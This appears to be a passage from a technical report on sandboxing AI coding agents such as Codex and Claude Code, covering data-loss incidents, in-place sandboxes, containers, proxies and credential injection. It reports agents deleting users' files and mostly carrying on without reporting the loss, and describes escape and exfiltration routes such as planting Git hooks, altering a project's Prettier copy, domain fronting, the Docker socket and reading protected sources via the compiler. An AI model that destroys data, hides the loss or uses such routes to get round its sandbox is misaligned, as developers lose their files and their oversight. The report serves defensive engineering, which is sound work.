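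The study gives a rough idea of how much harm a sandbox could prevent. Among the incidents and exploits, 42% involved harm outside the project (15% to system files, 14% to the user's own files and 13% to secrets). The other 58% or so affected the project itself, which a sandbox normally leaves writable. Secrets also stay exposed if the sandbox lets commands read the whole disk. Overwriting accounted for 44% of the harm, deletion for 39% and leaks for 17%.

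Among cases with a known outcome, 40% involved unrecoverable data, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to fix. In 68% of cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, so developers could not count on it to report the loss.

### Why the reports do not give a rate

One well-documented deletion of a home folder proves that an agent with full access can do it and, if the log survives, can show how it happened. Estimating how often it happens also requires the number of sessions that ended safely. Sottiaux called the deletions extremely rare, and some Slashdot commenters disputed this, but neither side gave a count of sessions.

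Estimating the rate of such losses from public posts requires knowing how many full-access sessions developers ran. Suppose 20 people posted about losses in a month and only one victim in ten posts, so there were really 200 losses. The rate would be one in 5,000 sessions if there were a million full-access sessions that month, but one in 500,000 if there were 100 million.

The concentration of deletions in full-access mode has the same problem. If 95% of Codex sessions ran with full access, about 95% of the deletions would occur there even if the sandbox made no difference. The stronger argument against the mode is that, with the sandbox on, the operating system would have refused most of the deletion that Shumer saw.

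Public reports are also a skewed sample. Reports of dramatic losses spread widely. Shumer's post had 4.5 million views, according to an article collected by the AI Incident Database. Developers have little reason to post about a deletion they can reverse with one Git command, so small and easily repaired losses are probably much more common than the 31% in the study suggests. Confidentiality agreements may also prevent employees from posting, as one Slashdot commenter pointed out. Ridicule discourages other developers. The one who lost 48,218 files deleted the Reddit post after commenters mocked the lack of a remote backup.

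Serious losses are more likely to become public when something survived. Kudish had backups and Guillemot had session logs. An agent that wipes a home folder can erase its own logs along with the files, leaving the victim unable to explain what happened. Stolen credentials are even easier to miss, since the file stays where it was. Among the study's cases where it is known whether the affected user noticed, 8% went unnoticed by the user and became known only because security researchers reported them.

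Victims can also get the cause wrong. In *Possible stale Cursor sandbox state after CLI exit*, a user of the Cursor agent suspected that its sandbox had contributed to the deletion of a workspace. Cursor, which like the user had an interest in the answer, replied that its sandbox could not have issued the deletion command. It traced the loss to a different tool that had run `rm -rf "$TMPDIR"`, another clean-up command that used a variable without checking its value.

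An individual account can show why someone was unprotected, which a count of permission modes would not. One contributor to *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, who lost about 240 GB, had started with the sandbox on. Codex could not create any files in the sandbox without running Python scripts, so the user turned on full access.

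## Sandboxing commands in place: what breaks and how it is repaired

An in-place sandbox can interfere with ordinary work, as it did for the user who lost about 240 GB, because it restricts tools that expect access to the whole machine. OpenAI and Anthropic document fixes for common cases. Some give the command access to one more folder or internet host. Others run the command on the bare host, which takes less effort but removes the protection entirely.

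OpenAI chose to sandbox commands in place because of what developers keep on their laptops. Its *Inside the Codex sandbox*, published in November 2026, describes the laptop as a personal development environment that its owner changes at will. Copying that environment into a container can take work, and some workflows need tools that run on the host. An in-place sandbox needs no copy, and Anthropic rates the effort of setting up its own sandbox as minimal on macOS and low on Linux. But the sandbox has to let existing tools reach whatever they depend on, so each default trades some protection for fewer failures.

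### How macOS and Linux confine a command

On macOS, Codex and Claude Code both use Seatbelt. The harness writes a profile listing the paths and network connections the command may use, then starts the command under that profile. macOS checks each file the command tries to open against both the profile and the usual file permissions.

On Linux, bubblewrap sets the limits by giving the command its own view of the file system. Claude Code also needs socat, a program that carries network traffic from the sandbox to a proxy outside it. An optional filter blocks Unix sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate. Bubblewrap relies on user namespaces, a kernel feature that lets an account without administrator rights create such a restricted view. The default security policy of Ubuntu 24.04 and later stops bubblewrap from using them, so a developer there may need administrator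 rights to install an exception before Claude Code's sandbox will run.

These sandboxes have had flaws. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that containment failures led Anthropic to revise its designs.

### Building a sandbox for Windows

Windows had no built-in mechanism that suited a coding agent. Before OpenAI built its own sandbox, Codex users on Windows could either approve nearly every command, including reads, or turn on full access. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* why OpenAI rejected three existing features. AppContainer isolates apps whose needs are known in advance, but an agent may run a shell, Git, Python or any other program. Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine without the developer's project and tools, and Windows Home does not include it. Marking the project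 as low-trust and running Codex at that level would have let every other low-trust program on the machine write to the project too.

OpenAI's first prototype used a restricted token, a record of identity and rights that Windows attaches to a process. With this token, Windows allows a write only if both the developer's account and an artificial identity that Codex creates for the sandbox have permission. Codex gives that identity write access to the project folder, except for `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` inside it. Windows therefore blocks commands from changing files elsewhere, even those the developer's account can change.

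Blocking the network was harder because the prototype was meant to work without administrator rights, which ruled out firewall rules. Codex instead set environment variables that sent network traffic to a dead address, and put fake versions of SSH programs ahead of the real ones in the search path. This stopped many ordinary tools, but a program that ignored the variables or opened its own connection could still reach the network.

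Codex currently creates two extra Windows accounts and runs commands under one of them. A firewall rule blocks all outbound traffic from one account, and Codex uses the other for commands that are allowed to go online. This enforces the network limit, but setup now needs administrator rights. A developer without them has to ask someone else, which may be difficult on a company laptop. The new accounts also cannot read the developer's own folder by default, so setup has to grant them access to it and to places such as `C:\Program Files`. Changing those permissions can be slow, and Codex does it in the background. On macOS, Codex only has to generate a different Seatbelt profile to change the limits.

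As of June 2026, Anthropic did not support Claude Code's sandbox on native Windows and told Windows users to run Claude Code in WSL2, a Linux environment inside Windows. If a developer enables the sandbox on native Windows, commands run unconfined unless the developer has set Claude Code to stop instead. The same happens when a Linux package the sandbox needs is missing. The sandbox works in WSL2, but sandboxed commands cannot start Windows programs such as `powershell.exe`, because WSL passes those requests to Windows through a Unix socket that the sandbox blocks.

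### Codex's workspace defaults

Codex's `:workspace` profile lets the agent write to the project without asking about every change, but not to `.git` or `.codex`. An agent that could write to `.codex` could loosen its own limits, and one that could write to `.git/hooks` could plant a script that Git would later run outside the sandbox with all the developer's permissions.

A sandbox that blocks writes to `.git` also makes `git commit` fail, because Git stores each commit there. Claude Code has a narrower rule for linked worktrees, which are extra working copies of one repository. Commands run in a linked worktree can write to the shared `.git` folder, so commits succeed, but they cannot write to its hooks or configuration, where changes would be dangerous.

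Read-only hooks block one way out of the sandbox, but the rest of the project is still exposed. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that alters the project's copy of Prettier, a code formatter, in the `node_modules` folder. Git usually ignores that folder, so `git status` may not list the change. If the developer's editor runs Prettier whenever a file is saved, the next save runs the altered program outside the sandbox. OpenAI relies partly on the model's training to guard against escapes like this.

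The profile also lets commands read almost any file the developer's account can read. Compilers and build tools use libraries, development kits and settings outside the repository, and OpenAI says that limiting reads to the project would break many ordinary workflows. As a result, a command can read a configuration file containing an API key.

A developer can block access to the most sensitive files. OpenAI shows a profile that denies access to every `.env` file in the project, and a profile can also deny exact paths such as `~/.ssh`. Claude Code's settings can block the whole home folder and reopen only the project. This is stricter but likely to break more, since many developers install compilers and language runtimes in their home folder. It is also easy to get wrong, because a dot means the project in the project's settings file but `~/.claude` in the user-wide file. The same lines in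 the user-wide file would leave the project's own files unreadable.

File rules do not protect secrets held in environment variables. Claude Code's sandboxed commands inherit those variables by default. Setting `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB` removes Anthropic and cloud-provider credentials from what they inherit.

Some projects have files that the compiler must read and the agent must not. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) describes running Claude Code in a container on a fluid-flow solver, some of whose source files contain unpublished or licensed models. A sandbox rule names a path and cannot specify which program may open it. Blocking the files therefore breaks the build, while exempting the build commands lets the agent run `gfortran -E`, which makes the Fortran compiler print a source file.

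Roy listed fifteen ways the agent could reach a protected file. The sandbox alone covered seven, permission rules alone covered one, both covered two and neither covered five. Roy tried only two of the fifteen and worked out most of the others from the vendor's documentation and how shells behave, so the count shows which routes each control can cover, not how often it would stop a leak.

Codex also blocks network access by default. This makes its broad read access tolerable, because a command that reads an API key cannot send it anywhere directly. But the block stops the agent from downloading dependencies.

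### Installing a package

A change that OpenAI made to Codex's instructions in early 2026 shows how this plays out. Its description survives in *Agent IDE*, a modified copy of Codex's source code. To reproduce the problem, a developer starts Codex in an empty folder with the `workspace-write` sandbox and `on-request` approvals, then asks for a Rust program that uses one outside library, `anyhow`. The session would run roughly like this:

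1. The model asks the harness to run `cargo build`. Cargo, Rust's package manager, would normally download the library and compile the program. The harness starts the command in the sandbox without asking anyone.
2. Cargo tries to contact the package registry, and the sandbox blocks it. Cargo prints `Could not resolve host: index.crates.io`.
3. The harness adds that message to the conversation. It looks the same as the error from a laptop with no Wi-Fi, and does not mention a sandbox. Before OpenAI's change, the model could take it for a temporary fault and not ask for wider access.
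4. Under the new instructions, the model treats such errors as probable effects of the sandbox and asks to run the command outside it. The developer, or an automated reviewer, decides.
5. If the answer is yes, Cargo runs without the sandbox and the build succeeds.

The approval in the last step lets Cargo run outside the sandbox with the developer's full access to files, although it only needed to reach a registry. Rust packages can include build scripts that run during compilation, so a stranger's code could then read the developer's SSH keys while it has network access.

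A narrower repair keeps the command in the sandbox and allows only the hosts it needs. This Codex profile follows the format in OpenAI's documentation:

```toml
default_permissions = "rust-project"

[permissions.rust-project]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.rust-project.network]
enabled = true

[permissions.rust-project.network.domains]
"index.crates.io" = "allow"
"static.crates.io" = "allow"
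```

The first host lists the available packages, and the second serves the files. Codex runs a proxy on the developer's machine, by default on port 3128, and sets environment variables that direct programs to send their requests through it. When Cargo requests `index.crates.io`, the proxy connects because the host is on the list. It refuses requests for any other host. The `enabled` line opens the network but does not start the proxy on its own, so a request to an unlisted host is a useful test of whether the proxy is blocking traffic.

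The repair has no effect if any settings file that Codex loads still contains `sandbox_mode`, because Codex then follows the older settings and ignores the profile. The developer would see the same error as before and might conclude that profiles don't work.

The install can then fail again because Cargo keeps downloaded packages in `~/.cargo`, which is outside the project and therefore read-only. Making the whole folder writable would fix this, but it would also let a malicious package replace the `cargo` program itself, which a standard Rust installation keeps in `~/.cargo/bin`. The developer would then run the replacement the next time they built anything outside the sandbox. For this reason, Anthropic warns against allowing writes to folders that hold programs on the shell's search path. Setting `CARGO_HOME` to a folder inside the project avoids the problem, but the packages must be downloaded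 again for each project. Anthropic names `npm`, `kubectl` and `terraform` as other commands that may need to write outside the project.

Claude Code handles the network refusal differently. Its proxy prompts the developer to approve each new host. If the developer approves, the host is added to the allowed list and the command continues inside the sandbox. In auto mode, the agent names the hosts a command needs so that the reviewer can evaluate them together with the command. Either way, the developer or reviewer decides whether commands may reach a particular host, which is easier than deciding whether a command may run with no limits.

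An agent can still leak files through an allowed host. Anyone can store data on `github.com`, so an agent that can reach it can upload files there. The npm registry uses the same host for downloads and uploads, so allowing it for package installs could also let an agent publish stolen files as a package. Claude Code's proxy checks only the host name the program supplies and does not inspect the encrypted traffic. A program can therefore use domain fronting, which means giving an allowed name and reaching a different site behind it. Anthropic suggests that companies needing more certainty use their own proxy to decrypt and inspect the traffic.

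### Tools that fail inside the sandbox

Anthropic's troubleshooting advice for Claude Code covers several tools that a longer list of hosts would not fix.

| What fails | Repair | What the repair gives up |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Commands that write outside the project, such as some uses of `npm` | Add the folder to `allowWrite` | Every sandboxed command can change that folder |
| `jest`, a JavaScript test runner, when it uses the file-watching service `watchman` | Run `jest --no-watchman` | No protection |
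| `gh`, `gcloud` and `terraform` on macOS, which may fail to verify servers' certificates | List them in `excludedCommands` | They run on the bare host, with the developer's logins |
| `docker` | List it in `excludedCommands` | It runs on the bare host and can reach the developer's files |
| Windows programs started from WSL2 | List them in `excludedCommands` | They run outside the sandbox |
| The sandbox itself, inside a container without special privileges | Turn on `enableWeakerNestedSandbox` | Commands can see information about other processes in the container |

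Only the `jest` repair costs nothing in security. The list also says nothing about how often each failure occurs.

Docker has no good repair of this kind. The `docker` command mostly sends requests through a Unix socket to the Docker engine, a separate service that runs outside the sandbox. An agent that can reach the socket can have the engine start a container with the developer's home folder mounted inside, and then read or delete whatever is there. Anthropic says that allowing the socket in effect gives access to the host. Codex profiles can allow individual Unix sockets, and OpenAI cites Docker as a reason to do so, but allowing only the Docker socket still exposes almost everything. A project that needs Docker fits better in a virtual machine with its own engine.

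Local servers are easier to accommodate. A web project's tests often start a server on the laptop and send it requests. By default, Codex's proxy blocks requests to the developer's machine and private network, which also protects databases, admin pages and company services that the laptop can reach. A developer can allow `localhost` by name and keep the rest of the block, or turn the block off with `allow_local_binding`. OpenAI turned it off in the configuration it published for its own staff, noting that this lets Codex interact with local servers. This suggests the block interfered with ordinary work there, although OpenAI doesn't say so.

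Some developers want to run the sandbox inside a container, but Bubblewrap needs to set up a fresh view of the running processes, which an unprivileged container does not allow. A weaker setting reuses the container's own view instead. Anthropic recommends it only where the container already provides all the isolation the developer needs. The inner sandbox then adds less, but it can still keep a command from writing outside the project or reaching an unlisted host.

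### Refusals that come from command rules

A developer who sees the agent blocked may blame the sandbox when a permission rule is responsible. Roy searched transcripts from seven weeks of research work, from June to the end of July 2026, and found 64 commands that Claude Code had refused because their text matched a rule. The search could not detect failures caused by the operating-system sandbox, so this count does not measure how often a sandbox interrupts work.

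In 54 of the 64 cases, the agent had chained several commands in one line, and the rule prohibited only one of them. For example, the agent would try to delete the build folder, configure the project and compile it with a single line starting `rm -rf`. A rule against deletion blocked the whole line, including the configuring and compiling. If the build folder was inside the project, an in-place sandbox would have allowed all three steps, because the agent may already write there.

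Roy attributed 28 of the refusals to rules that confined the agent to certain places, such as a single folder on a remote machine, and 26 to rules against destructive commands. Only four concerned the protected source files, and five were Roy's own tests. Roy warns against calculating a rate from these counts because the log omits commands that ran without trouble, and a refused command counts twice if the agent retried it.

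Text-based rules also take more work to maintain than a sandbox. Roy's rules for protecting two paths grew from 14 to 586 in five weeks, as the number of commands they named rose from 10 to 145. Even then, a short Python script could read the files. A sandbox needs one rule for each path and, apart from the gaps Roy found, applies it to every program the agent uses. It would probably also interrupt routine builds less often, provided its folders and hosts are configured correctly.

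### How many prompts a sandbox removes

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced the Claude Code sandbox, reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Anthropic does not give the number of users, the period or the method, and its staff may know better than most how to configure the tool. The figure is good evidence that the reduction can be large, but it does not predict how large it will be for a particular project.

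In October 2025, Claude Code asked before most commands by default, so sandboxing could remove many prompts. Auto mode now removes most of them without a sandbox. A developer who keeps the current defaults is therefore unlikely to see the same 84% reduction in prompts, and the case for enabling the sandbox rests more on limiting damage.

The reduction in prompts depends on a setting called auto-allow, which runs sandboxed commands without asking. The alternative setting sandboxes commands but still prompts. With auto-allow on, a sandboxed shell command can change a file without asking, even in Manual mode, where Claude's editing tool would ask before changing the same file. A developer who uses prompts to steer the agent would lose some of that control.

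In the snapshot of Codex actions at OpenAI, most stayed inside the sandbox. That figure is a share of all actions rather than a fall in prompts, but both results suggest that most of what a coding agent does fits inside a boundary around the project.

Users may also read prompts more carefully when there are fewer of them, since people in Anthropic's test with a planted command were least careful after 50 prompts. If the sandbox removes 84% of prompts, a user reaches the fiftieth after work that would otherwise have produced more than 300. However, the test did not include a sandbox, and the remaining prompts may be harder to judge than the ones the sandbox removed.

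In *Get in the box*, an April 2026 guide from the software consultancy Test Double, Joé Dupuis writes that once the sandbox is on, developers use Claude much as before but stop pressing the approve button. Dupuis thinks the sandbox should be on by default and prefers it to a reviewer alone, because a reviewer can wrongly approve or wrongly block a command. Dupuis recommends letting the sandbox handle most commands and sending the rest to auto mode. Anthropic says the sandbox slightly slows some file operations but gives no figures.

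### How leaving the sandbox becomes a habit

When a command fails in the sandbox, Claude can ask to rerun it outside, and Codex's instructions lead to a similar request. This keeps the agent from getting stuck. Developers who had to fix the settings before every unusual command might stop using the sandbox.

The request, though, reaches the developer just after the task has failed. The command looks familiar and approving it fixes the problem immediately, while refusing means having to find out which folder or host was missing. After a few successful installs, the developer has also come to see approval as harmless. An August 2026 post on Arrange Act Assert points out that a person judges an install command on its own, while the agent goes on to act on whatever comes next. In its example, an ordinary-looking repository leads the agent through a failed command and a helpful recovery step to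 a malicious download, and no single step looks dangerous.

Saved exceptions make the habit of running commands outside the sandbox permanent. A Codex user tired of approving `cargo build` might save a rule that lets everything starting with `cargo` run outside the sandbox. That rule would cover `cargo run` and `cargo test`, which run the project's code, including whatever the agent has just written. The agent could then run any program on the bare host, although the developer's settings would still show the sandbox as on. Claude Code's `excludedCommands` list can have the same effect. A company can require the sandbox on every machine, but it cannot stop a developer from adding entries to that list.

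The last step is to stop using the sandbox. A developer who has let the same command run outside it fifty times could reasonably see little difference between that and full access. The approved commands run the same either way, but full access also removes the limits on everything else the agent runs.

OpenAI advises developers to change the default limits, for example by adding a writable folder, rather than rely on one-off exceptions. This takes longer the first time but avoids a permission request each time after that. Developers with many small projects are the most likely to skip it, because they would have to work out the hosts and folders for each one. Vendors could reduce that work by offering to allow the blocked host whenever an install fails, as Claude Code does. Blocked folders are harder to handle this way, because the developer also has to know what else is in the folder.

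With Claude Code's strict setting, `allowUnsandboxedCommands` set to `false`, a command that cannot run in the sandbox fails until someone changes the settings. A team that turns this on before listing its package registries and cache folders will probably see the agent fail on the first install. Commands listed in `excludedCommands` still run outside the sandbox, even with this setting.

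## Containers and virtual machines: start-up time, toolchains and missing host state

A container or virtual machine starts without the developer's tools, logins and data, so the developer has to supply whatever the project needs. Boot time, which vendors mostly advertise, is the smallest part of the wait. Downloading and unpacking the project's software takes far longer, though a developer who keeps the environment does this only once. The logins, settings and data on the laptop are harder to supply, because the agent can leak or damage anything the developer copies in.

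### Where the waiting time goes

In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) timed 144 runs of Claude Code on software engineering tasks, each in its own container started with Podman, a program similar to Docker. Starting the container and the agent took 31% to 48% of the total time, depending on the model. The model's reasoning took 40% to 45%, and running tools took 13% to 24%.

With Claude Haiku 4.5, the average task lasted 5.8 minutes, and the start-up share was at the top of that range. The timings leave out the image download, which a developer has to wait for the first time. The budget below adds the download time for a 3.5 GB image, the study's average, over a 100 Mbit/s home connection.

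| Part of the task | Time | Basis |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Downloading the image, first use only | Up to 280 s | 3.5 GB at 100 Mbit/s |
| Starting the container and the agent | About 167 s | 48% of 5.8 minutes |
| Booting a separate kernel, in a microVM only | Under 1 s | Fedora Magazine's figure |
| Model reasoning | About 139 s | 40% of 5.8 minutes |
| Running tools | About 45 s | 13% of 5.8 minutes |

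The first run would take about ten and a half minutes, including seven and a half minutes of start-up before the model began work. With a connection ten times faster, the run would take a little over six minutes, and start-up would still be half of that.

The 167 seconds are probably near the high end for a container. Podman spent most of that time changing the ownership of files in the image to match the user IDs inside the container, which takes longer for bigger images. The figure also includes launching the agent, which happens on the bare host too. The budget assumes that the 5.8 minutes include start-up, and leaves out compression, which makes the download smaller, and unpacking, which adds time.

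*Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a smaller test. A container with three Python packages (pandas, PyTorch and NLTK) took 17.4 seconds to become ready on a machine with a 1 Gbit/s link and no copy of the image. Downloading and unpacking the layer that held the packages took 15.0 seconds, while starting the container and importing the packages took 2.1.

A microVM adds very little to either total. Fedora Magazine's guide to running agents in microVMs gives a boot time of hundreds of milliseconds. Firecracker, a microVM program designed for cloud servers, boots in 125 milliseconds, but according to a post on Docker's site, this figure does not apply to Docker Sandboxes, which use different software. Choosing a container over a microVM for its boot time would therefore save a developer less than a second on a task that lasts minutes.

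Start-up time matters more when the work is short. *Sandlock* (2026), a paper on a lightweight Linux sandbox, argues that the machinery of container images is out of proportion to a single Python command that runs for 50 milliseconds. A coding agent normally stays in one container for the whole session, so the 167 seconds would nearly double a three-minute task but add less than 5% to an hour of work.

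Installing dependencies is the part of setup that varies most. In the runs that Zheng and colleagues timed, package installation took only about 10% of the time spent on shell commands, because the images already contained each project's packages. Without such an image, the agent has to download the code and install everything itself. Cloudflare's *Backup and restore API for Sandbox SDK* (2026) warns that `git clone` and `npm install` "can take minutes". Cloudflare sells a way to avoid this wait, so it has a reason to emphasize it, but the estimate is plausible for a large JavaScript project.

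### Slow access to shared folders

Most local sandboxes share the project folder with the host so that the developer can see the agent's edits. Each file the agent reads then has to cross the boundary between host and sandbox. Docker's *Architecture* describes a cache, on by default, that reduces these crossings for work such as `git status` or scanning a folder, but gives no timings with or without it. Docker also advises against sharing a network drive or a cloud-synced folder, because every read and write would then travel over the network as well.

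The nearest published figures are for gVisor, a different kind of sandbox that handles a container's operating system requests itself instead of passing them to the host's kernel. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for agents in healthcare, reports that gVisor slows sequential file reads by 20% to 40% and adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a connection. If all the tool time in the budget above grew by 40%, the task would take 18 seconds longer, or about 5%. The slowdown could be much worse for a command that checks thousands of small files than for one that reads a single large file, because each small file needs separate requests.

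Developers can avoid part of the problem by sharing only the files they need to see. Fedora Magazine's set-up shares the source code but keeps the project's Python packages in a separate storage volume. This also prevents the host and the sandbox from breaking each other's packages, which can happen when they share a package folder. Many packages contain compiled code, so one installed on a Mac may not run in the Linux sandbox.

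### Prebuilt images, snapshots and environments that persist

With a prebuilt image, the tools are installed before the developer needs the container. Changing one layer of an image forces a rebuild of every layer after it, so the order of the layers affects how often the developer has to repeat installation steps. Fedora Magazine's example installs Claude Code and the Python package manager early, and puts the list of system packages, which changes more often, near the end.

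No image can contain everything an agent might need, because the agent chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one. Sivaraman and colleagues examined 6,833 agent sessions, including benchmark tasks, data analysis and debugging. In 30.8% of the sessions, the agent imported new packages after its first turn.

A snapshot can save more time than an image, because it can capture a program that is already running. Sivaraman and colleagues imported pandas, PyTorch and NLTK separately from a large shared image, which took 2.74 to 7.28 seconds each time. Restoring a snapshot from just after the import took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. From 50 such restores, they fitted a simple model of start-up time in seconds:

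*T* = 0.32 + 0.0031*M* + *R*

Here *M* is the memory the snapshot occupies in megabytes, and *R* is the time needed to import packages the snapshot lacks. In one example, a 32 MB snapshot holds pandas and three other common packages, so restoring it should take about 0.42 seconds. A script that also needs XGBoost would take 0.7 seconds longer. A single snapshot of every package reduces *R* to zero, but a 2,000 MB snapshot would take about 6.5 seconds to restore, even for a script that uses almost none of it. Their system, Readie, therefore keeps several small snapshots and picks the one with the lowest expected time. They report start-up 3 to 22 times faster than existing approaches with the same storage, but scripts ran only 1.3 to 3.3 times faster overall. They tested Python scripts, and a Rust or Java project that spends its time compiling would probably gain less.

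Other snapshots save only files. Vercel, which sells hosted sandboxes, says a quarter of its restores once took more than 40 seconds, and that parallel downloads and local caching brought three quarters of restores below one second. In *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026), a system for training coding agents without containers, copying prebuilt Python environments into a light sandbox took substantially less time than preparing containers.

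Vercel's teaching material warns that a snapshot from yesterday restores yesterday's code, packages and settings. The developer has to manually discard it when the project changes or rerun the set-up steps after restoring it. An out-of-date snapshot can be worse than a slow start if the agent spends the session working on a bug that someone already fixed that morning.

The simplest way to avoid the wait is to keep the environment. A Docker sandbox keeps its packages and images until the developer removes it. Sandboxes cannot share images, though, so a developer with six projects that need the same 3.5 GB image would store 21 GB. Keeping an environment for months also creates a security risk because code and secrets accumulate in it, so NVIDIA recommends limiting a sandbox's lifetime.

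Sharing a package cache between sandboxes would save downloads but connect environments that the developer meant to separate. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who describes how agents in separate sandboxes changed one another's behavior by leaving instructions in a shared package cache.

### Toolchains that do not fit

Sandboxes can also lack the tools a project needs. Docker Sandboxes, Fedora Magazine's microVMs and Prime Radiant's sandboxes all run Linux, but Xcode, Apple's toolchain for iPhone and Mac apps, runs only on macOS. An agent in one of these sandboxes can edit an iPhone app's source code but cannot build the app or run it in Apple's simulator. This affects many potential users, since 60.3% of the people with coding agents in Prasakis's survey used macOS.

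A virtual machine that runs macOS would solve this. Prasakis lists one such product, CUA, but describes it as heavy and meant for agents that operate a graphical interface. Developers of Apple software may therefore do better with an in-place sandbox, which leaves Xcode where it is.

Processor types cause a related problem. One of the sandboxes that Prime Radiant, an AI research lab, released in November 2026 emulates a 32-bit Intel-type processor inside Node.js. Current Macs have ARM processors, so they cannot directly run programs compiled inside this sandbox. Some toolchains no longer support 32-bit systems, and emulation is slow. A Linux virtual machine with the host's processor type avoids emulation, but a mismatch can still occur if the project's servers or container images use a different type.

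A sandbox that is itself a virtual machine may also be unable to run another. Willison asked Claude, working in one of Anthropic's cloud sessions, to test a microVM product. The test failed because the session's machine lacked the hardware support that virtual machines need, so Claude finished the job on a test machine that GitHub provides.

Memory is easier to misconfigure in a virtual machine than on the host. Fedora Magazine found that krun, the component that lets Podman run containers as microVMs, allows too little memory by default for agents, and Linux may kill programs that exceed the limit. A safe limit is hard to choose because memory use can vary widely. In one project, a medical imaging library, Zheng and colleagues measured an average of 264 MB but a peak of 4,060 MB. Running the tests took far more memory than anything else. Willison wrote in February 2026 that Deno's hosted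 sandbox offered at most 4 GB, which would leave that project almost no room.

On Windows, a Linux sandbox can instead make coding agents easier to use. Denicola (2026), in *My Agentic Coding Setup, July 2026*, calls agentic coding directly on Windows "essentially impossible" because models know Unix tools much better and have trouble with PowerShell's quoting rules. Denicola wanted a Linux machine for the agents whether or not it improved security.

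### What a couple of hours of set-up went into

Warski (2026), in *Secure & Dangerous Claude Code + VS Code setup*, lists what it took to run Claude Code without permission prompts in a dev container for Ox, a Scala project. Setting up the compiler was the easy part. Warski started from an official Java image, added the Scala build tool with a few lines, and had the container install Node.js, Claude Code and GitHub's command-line tool.

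Most of the remaining work replaced things that the laptop already had:

- Claude Code keeps its login and settings in two places in the home folder, so Warski stored the container's entire home folder in a volume that survives a rebuild. A script then corrected the volume's ownership.
- To let Claude use his personal instructions, Warski mounted those files from the laptop as read-only.
- He cut the container off from the laptop's SSH keys and created a GitHub token with limited permissions. The repository's address then had to change from SSH to HTTPS.
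- Git needed a name and email address for the commits.
- Claude Code required a separate login for the editor and the terminal. The usual browser login could not return to the container, so he had to copy a code across by hand.

Even after all this, Claude could still send the source code anywhere, because Warski left network limits for a later version. Warski thinks following "easy" solutions from an AI probably doubled the time. The account covers one developer and one project, and a second project would take less time because much of the configuration carries over.

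The finished container then gradually drifts from the laptop's setup. Warski's file specifies version 1.12.0 of the build tool, so the container will keep that version after he upgrades the tool on his laptop, until somebody edits the file. The agent can also make the container differ from its file. If it installs a missing system library by hand, the tests pass until the next rebuild removes the library. Mark Cavage, Docker's president, told TechTarget that agents "break the container model" because they start by changing an environment meant to stay fixed.

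Working in the same container as the agent removes most of this drift, because the developer and the agent then use the same tools. Warski did this by connecting his editor to the container. It also helps to have the agent add new packages to the file that defines the image, so that a rebuild includes them. Keeping that file in the repository lets colleagues use it and review changes to it.

### Forwarding only the commands

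Much of Warski's list concerned the agent program rather than the project. Prime Radiant's design avoids that part by leaving the agent on the laptop. Willison (2026) describes the design in *External sandboxes for coding agents*. Claude Code, Codex or Pi runs on the Mac as usual, with its login, settings and session history. When the model issues a command, the agent sends it to a small server on the same computer, which runs it in a Linux virtual machine and returns the output. The developer chooses which folders the virtual machine can see and whether it can change them. The virtual machine has no network access unless the developer turns on a proxy and lists the permitted hosts.

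To try the sandbox with Pi, a developer needs only Node.js and two commands. The first starts the sandbox, and the second starts Pi with its own file and shell tools switched off, because any tool still running on the Mac would bypass the virtual machine. Claude Code and Codex need a little more configuration.

Willison gives two reasons for keeping the agent outside the sandbox: the agent cannot modify itself or its immediate surroundings from inside it, and the boundary is easier to audit. The hosted service Sprites instead puts the agent inside with the code. This also confines hooks and other helper programs, which would presumably stay on the laptop with the agent if the sandbox were external.

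The virtual machine still needs the project's compilers and packages, so the design removes the login and settings work but not the toolchain work. Prime Radiant describes all three of its sandboxes as prototypes. The v86 version is the slow, emulated one described above, and the other two use Apple's container software and QEMU, a general-purpose virtual machine program.

### Credentials that never enter the sandbox

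An agent needs credentials to push code, install private packages or call a web service, and isolation alone does not protect them. Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) points out that an agent with too many permissions in a container or microVM "still holds every key it was handed".

Credential injection allows the agent to use a key without seeing it. In Docker's version, a request to a web service passes through these steps:

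1. Inside the sandbox, the setting that would normally hold the key contains a meaningless placeholder.
2. The agent's program puts the placeholder in the request and sends it. The request leaves the microVM through a proxy on the laptop.
3. The proxy checks whether the network rules allow that destination.
4. If they do, the proxy fetches the real key from the laptop and replaces the placeholder with it.
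5. The service answers, and the proxy passes the response back to the agent.

A hijacked agent can copy the placeholder, but the copy is useless elsewhere. Nono uses the same method and can fetch the real key from a password manager such as 1Password. It also gives each tool call its own placeholder, which expires when the call ends. With Cloudflare's hosted sandboxes, the developer writes a short function that adds the key to outgoing requests, so the sandbox needs no placeholder.

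Injection prevents theft of the key but not misuse. While the agent is running, it can send any request the key permits, including one that deletes a repository. It can also use the key to read private data and send it to another permitted host. The developer still has to limit the key, as Warski did with the GitHub token.

Docker's proxy replaces placeholders only in web requests and forwards other traffic unchanged, so a database password or an SSH key would have to be inside the sandbox to work. Moving a repository from SSH to HTTPS, as Warski did for a different reason, lets a proxy handle its traffic. The proxy has to decrypt an encrypted request to change it, so programs in the sandbox must trust the proxy's certificate, and some may refuse.

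### Databases, browser sessions and the temptation to mount everything

A missing database is easier to replace than a missing login if the project already defines the database in a container file. In Docker Sandboxes, for example, the agent can start a fresh database inside the sandbox. The new database is empty, so the developer has to provide sample data. Using a separate database like this would have protected Bruno Lemos's production database, provided the sandbox held no login for it.

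Browser sessions do not transfer either. Denicola's virtual machine has no graphical desktop, and agents there install browser tools such as Playwright when they need to view a page or take a screenshot. Denicola has not found this a problem, but a newly installed browser is not logged in to anything, so testing pages behind a login requires a test account or a manual login.

Files that Git ignores also go missing. In Docker's clone mode, the agent works on its own copy of the repository and can only read the original. This protects the developer's uncommitted work from deletion, but an ordinary clone omits ignored files such as `.env`, which the program may need in order to start.

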